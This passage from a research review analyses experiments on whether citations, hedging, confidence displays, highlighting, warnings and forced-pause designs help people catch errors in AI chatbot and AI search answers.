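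People gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. This may be because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it, so the finding doesn't by itself show that checking lowers trust. Ding and colleagues favour this explanation, which they base on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Some questions may also produce answers that people both doubt and want to check. To measure how checking affects trust, researchers would have to randomly assign people to open the sources or not, then compare the two groups' ratings.

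The experiment measured trust and a light form of checking, but not whether people accepted the answers. Participants asked whatever they liked, and nobody recorded whether the answers were right.

### Links in Google's AI answers

For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral ran a preregistered experiment in spring 2024 with 4,927 Americans, a sample that broadly matched the adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Every participant got the same nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI summaries.

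Li and Aral randomly assigned people to six groups. One saw the answers as plain text and learned that AI had written them. Another saw the same text laid out as an ordinary Google featured snippet, with a note that AI had not written it. A third saw the AI answers with clickable links. The other groups saw other additions, such as highlighting of uncertain passages, which lowered trust. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score. People also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

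| Compared with plain AI answers | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Same text presented as ordinary search | +0.04 (p = 0.27) | +0.14 (p = 0.02) |
| AI answers with links | +0.09 (p = 0.03) | +0.12 (p = 0.04) |

The paper's headline finding that people trust AI search less than ordinary search is based on the first trust figure. That difference was significant in the main analysis, which treated each person's nine ratings as separate evidence. The p-values in the table come from a stricter test, in which Li and Aral reshuffled people among the groups 500 times to see how often chance alone produced a difference at least as large. By that test, the difference in trust could easily be due to chance, but the difference in willingness to share remained significant. The effect of links on trust also remained significant, though the gain was small, at less than a tenth of a point.

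Li and Aral tested whether bad links also raise trust by replacing one link in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not significant, and they conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid or made up. The test does not support a conclusion that broad, because the other links in each answer were still good and people had to click on the bad one to discover the problem. They might react differently to an answer in which every link was invented.

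A more telling example is Google's own mistaken answer about government policy to fight inflation. It recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Adding links still significantly raised trust in this answer. Links made a significant difference for only three of the nine questions, so the result needs repeating.

People who had links spent about six seconds longer and made 0.3 more clicks per answer. Even if all the extra clicks went to links, that is about one link click for every three answers. People who got a bad link in their first answer, when they were reading most slowly, did not trust that answer significantly less.

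### Sources and over-reliance

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) provides the best evidence that sources can reduce over-reliance. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured whether people accepted right and wrong answers. In August 2024, 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with two options each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. People could open the links but not do their own searches.

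| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 4.9 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 5.4 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.5 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 5.6 |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted more of the wrong answers than the right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so the wrong answers probably sounded more plausible. Adding sources alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

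Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong, even though people accepted fewer of its wrong answers. People rated wrong answers as better justified when they had sources (3.9 out of 7, compared with 2.8 for a bare answer). If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, as the two earlier experiments mostly did, they might have concluded that sources make people more credulous. Higher trust in answers with citations therefore doesn't show that people will accept more wrong ones.

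Chatbots normally explain their answers, so the last two rows of the table are closer to everyday use. In those rows, sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 83% to 77%, about the same rate as for answers with neither sources nor explanations. Without explanations, sources reduced acceptance by 10 points, but the difference between the two reductions may be due to chance.

On these figures, removing the explanations and keeping the sources would help people answer more questions correctly only if the chatbot were wrong more than about 43% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, people would get about 77% right with both explanations and sources, and 71% with sources alone. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate chatbot's answers in the same way, which is uncertain.

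Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. For example, the explanation for its wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as 213 million, roughly half of the 430 million it gave for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations were contradictory, and the researchers didn't add the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier to get right anyway. In Si and colleagues' experiment, contradictions were the most common reason for rejecting an explanation, but people still accepted most of Theta's wrong answers that had contradictory explanations.

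The sources in this experiment were unusually good. Kim and colleagues took them from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found them all real and relevant, and generally accurate. The researchers expect that broken or worthless links wouldn't help people and might make wrong answers look more trustworthy.

### Who opens the sources

Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had them. Overall, participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that offered one. Yazan and colleagues found a similar split between people who always checked and people who never did.

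When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Part of this gap may be because careful people are more likely to open sources. Still, 63% of those who opened a source answered incorrectly, perhaps because they skimmed the page or opened one that didn't settle the question.

Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. The participants checked the sources for 64% of the answers that had them. The presence of a researcher probably explains much of the difference from the online experiment. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until they found the mistake by checking the sources. But in four of the 30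 cases where people checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026) also found low rates of checking in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*. They asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate, but did not mention the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of students holding the cursor over references, at about 22%, and clicking on them, at about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots whose references were poor.

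Ouyang and Narechania suggest that the students accepted answers because they sounded plausible. The students may also have judged some answers from what they already knew, since some questions were familiar ones, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. Using nine chatbots one after another may have tired them too. The study had only 12 students, all from one university, so the exact percentages mean little, but they are in line with the online experiments and far above the rate at which Wikipedia readers click on references.

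Experts check more, but they also open fewer sources with an AI search tool than with Google. In *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025), 21 people with technical expertise asked questions about their own fields and about matters of public debate. Each used Google and one of three AI tools (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat), and the researchers encouraged them to explore the links. They opened about one source per question with the AI tools and 3.8 with Google. This is partly because the AI tools displayed few sources, 4.3 on average, of which the experts opened roughly a quarter. It is also because Google's links were useless until someone opened them.

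The experts checked more when a question went against their opinions, for example if someone who thinks zoos should exist had to ask why they should not. They opened an average of 1.7 sources on such questions, compared with 0.5 when the question matched their view. This fits Sperber and colleagues' account of vigilance, in which people look harder at claims that clash with what they believe. It also means people are least likely to discover a bad citation when it supports something they already think.

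### Making the evidence harder to miss

Since so few people open links, some designers have tried showing the evidence alongside the answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches claims in an AI's answer about scholarly papers to evidence from those papers. In a test with 26 people, the interface lowered trust in the AI but did not significantly change how much people relied on its answers or how confident they were. One suggested explanation is that people trusted the AI less but the interface more. Many participants also made few changes to the AI's text because they were short of time, so they may have had doubts they could not act on. A sample this small could also easily miss a modest change in reliance.

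Expressions of uncertainty in a chatbot's answers might instead prompt people to check the sources. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this with six people in a 2025 pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. Each answer came with a source that either supported it or was plainly irrelevant, and half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". People opened the source for 70% of the answers with such a phrase and 30% of those without one. When they had opened the source, they adopted 58% of the answers it supported and 16% of those for which it was irrelevant.

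Sohn and colleagues also report that expressing doubt lowered adoption more when the source was irrelevant (by 10 points) than when it matched (by 7). That difference is two answers out of 60. More seriously, the published totals imply that people adopted about 62% of the answers with unopened matching sources and nearly all of those with unopened irrelevant ones. People who didn't open a source couldn't know whether it matched, so the two rates should have been about equal. The pilot is a reasonable basis for a larger experiment, but not for conclusions about how doubt and citations combine.

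### Whether the sources support the answers

Opening a source helps only if it reveals whether the answer is right. All 21 experts in Venkit and colleagues' study noticed citations that did not support the statements they were attached to, and 18 noticed claims with no citation. One expert knew that a statement was true but could not find it in the cited source. Another admitted to normally seeing that there was a source and not verifying it. The experts were looking for faults, so their complaints don't show how common the faults are.

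*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues in which 25% of the citations from AI search engines did not support the sentence they accompanied. Researchers still often quote this figure, but AI search has changed too much since 2023 for it to apply to current systems. The experiments on trust include small checks of their own, with varied results. Two of the nine Google answers that Li and Aral collected in January 2024 conflicted with their sources or answered a different question. Kim and colleagues found no fake or irrelevant sources from Perplexity in summer 2024.

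Even a real and relevant source may contradict the answer that cites it. To get sources for Theta's wrong answers, Kim and colleagues asked Perplexity why each wrong answer was correct. It returned mostly accurate pages, which is presumably why opening them helped some people catch the error. An audit that checked only whether the links worked and were on topic would have missed that many of them didn't support the answer.

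Ouyang and Narechania rated the quality of 1,517 references from the nine chatbots in July 2025. They scored each reference out of 20 for how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was, and marked down invented or inaccessible ones. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 15.5, while Hunyuan-TurboS, from the Chinese company Tencent, averaged 11.7. All three are now old models. The scores depend on two researchers' judgement and don't measure how often a source supports the claim it is attached to.

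The chatbots also differed in how much they cited, with DeepSeek averaging 2.1 references per answer and Claude always giving ten. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports on Chinese law, systems that gave more references scored much lower on the trustworthiness of their citations (a correlation of −0.92). According to the paper, this does not mean that fewer citations are better, because a legal report needs enough authorities to support it. Automatic checks improved one system's trustworthiness score. Removing citations that did not exist raised it from 0.74 to 0.81, and a fuller revision raised it to 0.89.

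The sources a system cites can change from one search to the next. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search, its AI summaries and its Gemini 2.5 Flash model. On average, 18% of the sources that appeared in either the ordinary results or the AI summary appeared in both. When the researchers ran 100 queries twice, the overlap between the two runs was 78% for ordinary search, 66% for AI summaries and 46% for Gemini. Two auditors checking the same system on the same day could therefore see quite different citations, and a user who repeats a question may not find the same source again.

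The AI systems also relied less on well-known websites. The top source came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 53% of queries in ordinary search, 40% in AI summaries and 33% in Gemini. An obscure site may be reliable, so popularity is a poor measure of quality. For queries about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues also used credibility ratings, which were available for about half the sources. Of the rated sources, 10.6% had questionable credibility in ordinary search, 11.4% in AI summaries and 15.0% in Gemini.

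One AI summary in their records shows how a list of citations can mislead. Before the boxers Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua had fought, Google's summary named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but the only one that supported this claim was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

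## Effects of hedging and confidence displays

A chatbot could help people decide which answers to check by showing where it is likely to be wrong. It can do this with a verbal hedge ("I'm not sure, but ibuprofen seems safe with those tablets"), a number ("70% confident"), or colour on the doubtful parts of an answer. These signals vary from answer to answer, unlike a standing notice that chatbots make mistakes. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* treats hedging language separately from links, which give people something to inspect rather than conveying how sure the assistant is.

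Hedging helps users find a chatbot's errors only if it is more common on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and hedges on 25. A user checks only the hedged answers and catches 80% of the errors among them. If 15 of the hedged answers are wrong, the user catches 12 errors. If the chatbot hedges at random, only about 5 of the hedged answers are wrong, and the user catches about 4. With random hedging, the user may also trust the other 75 answers more because they carry no hedge, although about 15 of them are wrong.

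Confidence labels can be well calibrated and still not help people choose which answers to check. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and labels every answer "80% confident", its labels are perfectly calibrated, but they don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

### Hedges in medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of hedge in *I'm Not Sure, But*. In September 2023, 404 American online workers answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three groups saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and attributed to a fictional "AI system A". The answers were right for four of the eight questions.

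One group had no AI, and a second saw AI answers without hedges. In the third, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the fourth, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not signal that an answer was more likely to be wrong. The table gives estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

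| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Said they had searched the internet | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Minutes per question | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Willingness to use the AI, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller, nonsignificant effects in the same direction. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters, but the evidence for this is weak. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, the impersonal hedge made more difference, lowering agreement from 84.7% for unhedged answers to 70.9% for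 hedged ones, while the first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%. The clearer difference is that first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, which may give companies a reason to avoid them.

The first-person group was about as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on answers with one (75.7%), so its advantage over the group that saw no hedges wasn't confined to the hedged answers. People may have correctly taken the hedges as a sign that the whole system was unreliable. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the hedges meant that the AI had trouble with that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought they were there to avoid liability or make the AI seem thoughtful.

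An exploratory analysis separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The table gives the share of questions that people answered correctly.

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Even randomly placed hedges did more good than harm here, because the AI was wrong half the time. With a more accurate AI, they would more often cast doubt on right answers. If people reacted the same way, random first-person hedges would lower accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, and random impersonal hedges would do so above about 57%. For its hedges to help users, a chatbot that is usually right would have to be much more likely to hedge when it is wrong than when it is right.

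People without the AI were the most accurate and the fastest. This partly reflects the AI's poor accuracy. When the AI was right, people who saw its answers without hedges were more accurate than people who had no AI (88.5% against 77.9%), but when it was wrong they were much less accurate (33.0% against 64.7%). Adding a first-person hedge to a wrong answer closed only part of this second gap.

It is less clear whether hedges made people check. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. But they didn't click on the AI's links significantly more often when it hedged, unlike the six people in Sohn and colleagues' pilot. People also overstated how often they checked the links, or used a loose definition of checking. Across the three groups with AI, they said they had relied on their own reading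 of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they opened a link for only 31% to 35%. One person assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. The researchers did not log people's own searches, so the reported increase in searching may be inflated too.

### What readers infer from an explanation

A language model assigns probabilities to the answers it could give, and these probabilities partly track whether the answers are correct. Users normally see only the text of the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches users. Across the main experiments, 301 Americans each read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which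 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini, which answered trivia questions.

One measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, but the confidence of people who had read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%. The probabilities therefore contained much more information about which answers were right than readers got from the explanations.

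People were also overconfident in the models' multiple-choice answers. However, Steyvers and colleagues had picked questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who expected better may have had a fair idea of how accurate chatbots usually are. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people could hardly tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

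In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied whether the models' answers included the phrase "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and whether they came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People's confidence rose and fell with the phrase, as it should. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same test as before, people scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and the confidence phrase, which was not a meaningful difference.

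Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to match. For these responses, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, people gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer, even when they correctly doubted the model's. A well-placed hedge alone can reduce false confidence, but people usually also need another source to correct an error.

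### Two experiments with coloured text

Two experiments on colouring seem to disagree. In one, people caught more errors, and in the other they merely trusted the answers less.

In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues again asked people to choose the SUV with more cargo space for its length. All 120 participants used a search tool built on GPT-3, an even older model than the one in the first experiment. For some participants, the tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less and green if the probability was higher. Others saw only the red colouring, and a control group saw plain text.

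The model usually got the first two comparisons right and the third wrong. On the third, 26% of the control group chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. In the control group, 19 people began the last two tasks by asking for a full comparison of the two vehicles, and only two of them asked a meaningful follow-up question on either task. Among people who saw colours and began the same way, 5 of 24 followed up when the model's figures were right, and 15 of 31 when they were likely to be wrong.

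The experiment made this kind of checking unusually effective. The researchers had secretly given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the third task, so the red appeared mostly on wrong figures, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right ones. In ordinary use, a chatbot may repeat its mistake. Even under these conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong vehicle.

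In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral showed 817 of their participants Google's AI answers with coloured passages. They coloured the passages by hand, using green for statements backed by valid references and orange for claims where they had found conflicting evidence online. On seven-point scales, participants rated the coloured answers 0.16 points lower than plain AI answers for trust and 0.18 points lower for willingness to share.

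| | Spatharioti and colleagues | *Human Trust in AI Search* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between two vehicles | Rate nine ready-made answers |
| What was coloured | Measurements, by the model's own probability | Claims, by whether online evidence agreed |
| Did the colours track errors? | Yes, by design | Not tested |
| What people could do about a doubtful passage | Ask again and probably get the right figure | Lower their rating |
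| Outcome | Correct choices | Trust and willingness to share |

Li and Aral's results don't support their claim that highlighting made people less willing to trust and share answers whether the confidence shown was high or low. No answer was highlighted only in green. Each person saw some answers with both colours and some with only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower for the orange-only answers. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, so if people saw the two versions about equally often, answers with both colours had almost no effect on trust (−0.16 + 0.34/2 = 0.01). The same calculation for willingness to share gives a slight increase. The orange-only answers apparently caused the average drop in trust, which is the intended effect of a warning colour.

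Highlighting significantly lowered trust in Google's mistaken answer about inflation, which was appropriate, but it also lowered trust in the answer about climate change, in which Li and Aral report no error. People who saw highlighting spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw plain text, so they may have relied on the colours instead of reading carefully. They couldn't open any sources, because the researchers had removed the links.

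The two experiments are therefore compatible. In the study by Spatharioti and colleagues, people's ratings of the tool's reliability averaged 4.1 out of 5 without colours, 4.0 with both colours and 3.8 with only red. None of these differences was significant, even though the colours had doubled the share of correct choices. Li and Aral did not measure choices, so they could have missed a similar benefit.

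The effect of colour highlighting also depends on how the highlighted parts are chosen. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a programming experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which highlighting the parts of AI-written code that a programmer was likely to edit worked better than highlighting the parts to which the model had given a low probability.

### Confidence displays that reduced checking

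People say they would use confidence displays to decide what to check. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), all the participants thought it important to know how confident a chatbot was, especially on high-stakes subjects such as health. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high" or "low". Some treated confidence less as a measure of truth than as a guide to where to spend their effort, as designers hope users will. Many said a confidence score was not enough by itself.

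An experiment that recorded checking found something different. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. People could open links supplied with each answer or use a search tool on the same page. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and the others saw one of three displays:

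- a bar showing a single uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own score
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

The diagram led people to search less and visit the links less often. The bar and the diagram made people less confident in their final answers, but neither made them agree with the AI more often. The shading increased agreement with the AI. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest this may be because the questions were so hard.

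The diagram may have discouraged checking because it laid out and scored the arguments on both sides, which made it look as if the answer had been checked. But the same model produced the answer, the arguments and the scores, so people who used the diagram instead of a search were still relying on the AI, even if they felt less sure of the result.

The effect of the shading is harder to explain. Spatharioti and colleagues also used word probabilities, and their colours made people more careful. However, they coloured only the measurements and arranged for the low probabilities to coincide with errors. Villavicencio and colleagues shaded ordinary prose and did not select answers with accurate scores, because they wanted to reproduce current methods, which are often overconfident about wrong answers. A word's probability also depends on how predictable the phrasing is, so a fluent but false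 sentence could have had very little red, which people may have taken as a sign that it was true.

Villavicencio and colleagues attribute the differences to how finely each display divided the uncertainty. But the displays also differed in appearance, how the researchers calculated the scores, and how much extra text people had to read. The experiment can't separate these possible causes, and with an average of 48 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest change in accuracy. It does show that a display meant to encourage caution can reduce checking, so designers can't assume people will use such a display the way they say they would.

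### How often chatbots hedge

All of these experiments added hedges or confidence displays to the answers. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI systems hedge by default. They put 11,000 real search queries to several systems and counted tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and words of certainty, such as "always" and "never". Google showed an AI summary for only 58% of the queries. The last row of the table is the product of the first two.

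| | GPT-4o mini without search | GPT-4o mini with search | Google's AI summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 87 | 140 | 83 |
| Tentative words, share of all words | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Certainty words, share of all words | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Tentative words per answer (approximate) | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Huang and colleagues found that adding search to GPT-4o mini reduced the share of tentative words by 40%. They also report a reduction in hedging of up to 60%, but that figure is a less fair comparison because it sets Google's summaries against GPT-4o mini, a different company's model, so search may not be the cause. They describe the language of confidence as preserved, but certainty words also became rarer, by about 30% with search and 50% in Google's summaries, which were smaller declines than those in tentative words.

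GPT-4o mini's rate of tentative words fell with search mostly because its answers were longer. They contained about as many tentative words as its answers without search, spread over 60% more text. Readers might still find them more confident, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised confidence. Google's summaries were about as long as GPT-4o mini's answers without search but had fewer than half as many tentative words. On technology, Google's summaries contained much less hedging than GPT-4o mini's answers with search, but on history, education and business they contained about as much.

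Less hedging can be appropriate, for example when a model has just found a museum's opening hours on the museum's website rather than answering from memory. Huang and colleagues argue that the search systems sound more certain than their sources warrant, but their word counts mainly compare one system with another, not each answer with its own sources. They also did not test how readers responded, or whether the answers with hedges were more likely to be wrong.

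## Effects of warnings, check buttons and enforced pauses

Companies can also change how people receive a chatbot's answers without changing the answers. They can post a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes, add a button for checking an answer, or hold the answer back until the person has thought about the question.

### A button for checking the answer

In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar tested a warning and two kinds of check button on 477 people who believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent the assistant one question from a list and got false information in reply. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Penn State University's account of the experiment. Participants then rated the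 assistant's credibility.

Liao and Sundar randomly assigned people to a more or less conversational assistant and to one of four arrangements, which made eight groups of about 60:

- no warning and no button
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that people could click to check whether evidence supported the answer
- a button that they had to click before they could continue

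The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. When clicking was optional, nearly half did it, whereas people in Kim and colleagues' experiment opened a source for only 26% of the answers that offered one. People would probably click less often in ordinary use, because Liao and Sundar's participants thought they were testing a product, had only one answer to check, and in some cases had just read something absurd.

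Random assignment makes it fair to compare whole groups, such as everyone who saw the icon and everyone who saw no warning. The required button best tests the effect of checking, because both trusting and suspicious people had to click it. People chose whether to click the optional button, and someone who found the ginger claim ridiculous had more reason to click and would have given it a low rating anyway. The gap between those who clicked and those who didn't therefore probably exaggerates the effect of clicking.

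A company deciding whether to add an optional button would need to compare everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't. If clicking lowers a false answer's credibility rating by one point and half the people offered the button click it, the average rating falls by only half a point, which is harder to detect in groups of about 120.

Every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment didn't test whether the buttons would also have made people doubt true answers. A button that led to good evidence might instead have raised trust in true answers.

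### The effect of a conversational style

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people relying less on the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. Sundar had earlier expected a humanlike interface to lower trust by weakening the favourable stereotype of machines as objective. The new result suggests that conversation also weakens an unfavourable stereotype, which would raise trust. The researchers randomised the assistant's style, so it must have caused the difference in credibility. They only measured the heuristic, so its role is less certain.

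In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither a warm tone nor references to the user's background made an assistant more persuasive, and the neutral version without such references persuaded people most. People also trusted its competence slightly more (5.09, against 4.79 to 4.87 for the other versions), though this difference could be due to chance. One suggested explanation is that people who want to be accurate listen more to a source that seems cold but competent than to one that seems warm but incompetent.

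This seems to conflict with Yazan and colleagues' experiment, in which a warm chatbot doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. But the experiments tested different things. A conversational assistant isn't necessarily warm, and people can find an assistant credible without changing their minds.

### Standing disclaimers

Many chatbots always display a notice that they can make mistakes. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (2026), Knor, Reiss and colleagues tested whether such notices make people want to check an answer. They showed 1,417 people in Germany AI search answers about the 2024 European elections and asked which ones they would verify. They randomly varied whether the answers carried a disclaimer, as well as their topic, accuracy and cited sources.

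Neither disclaimers nor citations significantly increased how often people chose to verify an answer, but the answer's content did affect that choice. People were more likely to want to check an answer if they already doubted its accuracy, and less likely if it cited a highly credible source, regardless of how much they themselves trusted that source.

Knor and colleagues warn that verification cues may unintentionally reduce scrutiny. Their results support this for credible sources, but for disclaimers they show only that scrutiny did not increase significantly. Checking less when an answer cites a good source is reasonable if the source supports the answer, but the reader can't know that without opening it. The experiment also measured intentions to check, not actual checking.

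Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they considered. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, a "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice did not change how closely medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues found that an intervention focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the particular false claims they read.

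Descriptions of where a system tends to fail are more useful than a standing notice, which can't show people which answers to check. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. In the automation experiments, seeing an aid fail during training was also more effective than being told it might fail.

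Companies may also want disclaimers for legal reasons, but Blanchard and colleagues think the protection is limited. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on its website.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people as they make a decision so that they think about the problem instead of accepting the first plausible answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety-critical fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

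Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 American online workers. People saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. In a quarter of the questions, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the highest in carbohydrates.

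In one forcing design, people answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, with a message on screen that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. For comparison, other participants had no AI or saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note of the AI's confidence. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

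| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. It made no significant difference to accuracy across all questions. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% with forcing. That 5-point drop could be due to chance. If it is real, and people would treat a more accurate AI the same way, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points with an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time.

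The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so we can't tell from the experiment which is best. Evidence from chatbots gives little reason to expect that making people ask for advice will help much. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people said "I don't know" about as rarely when they had to request the AI's answer as when it appeared automatically.

### Who benefited and who objected

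People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simpler ones (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted them slightly less and wanted to use them slightly less often, but these differences were not significant. Across the designs, people did best when the AI was wrong if they were using the systems they trusted and liked least. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a trade-off between what works and what users will accept. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so lower trust in it was arguably justified.

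Buçinca and colleagues also divided people by "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and concluded that forcing mainly helped those who enjoy it more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised that group's share of fully correct answers, which gave both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. The other group's share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. The evidence that forcing widens the gap between the groups therefore depends on the measure.

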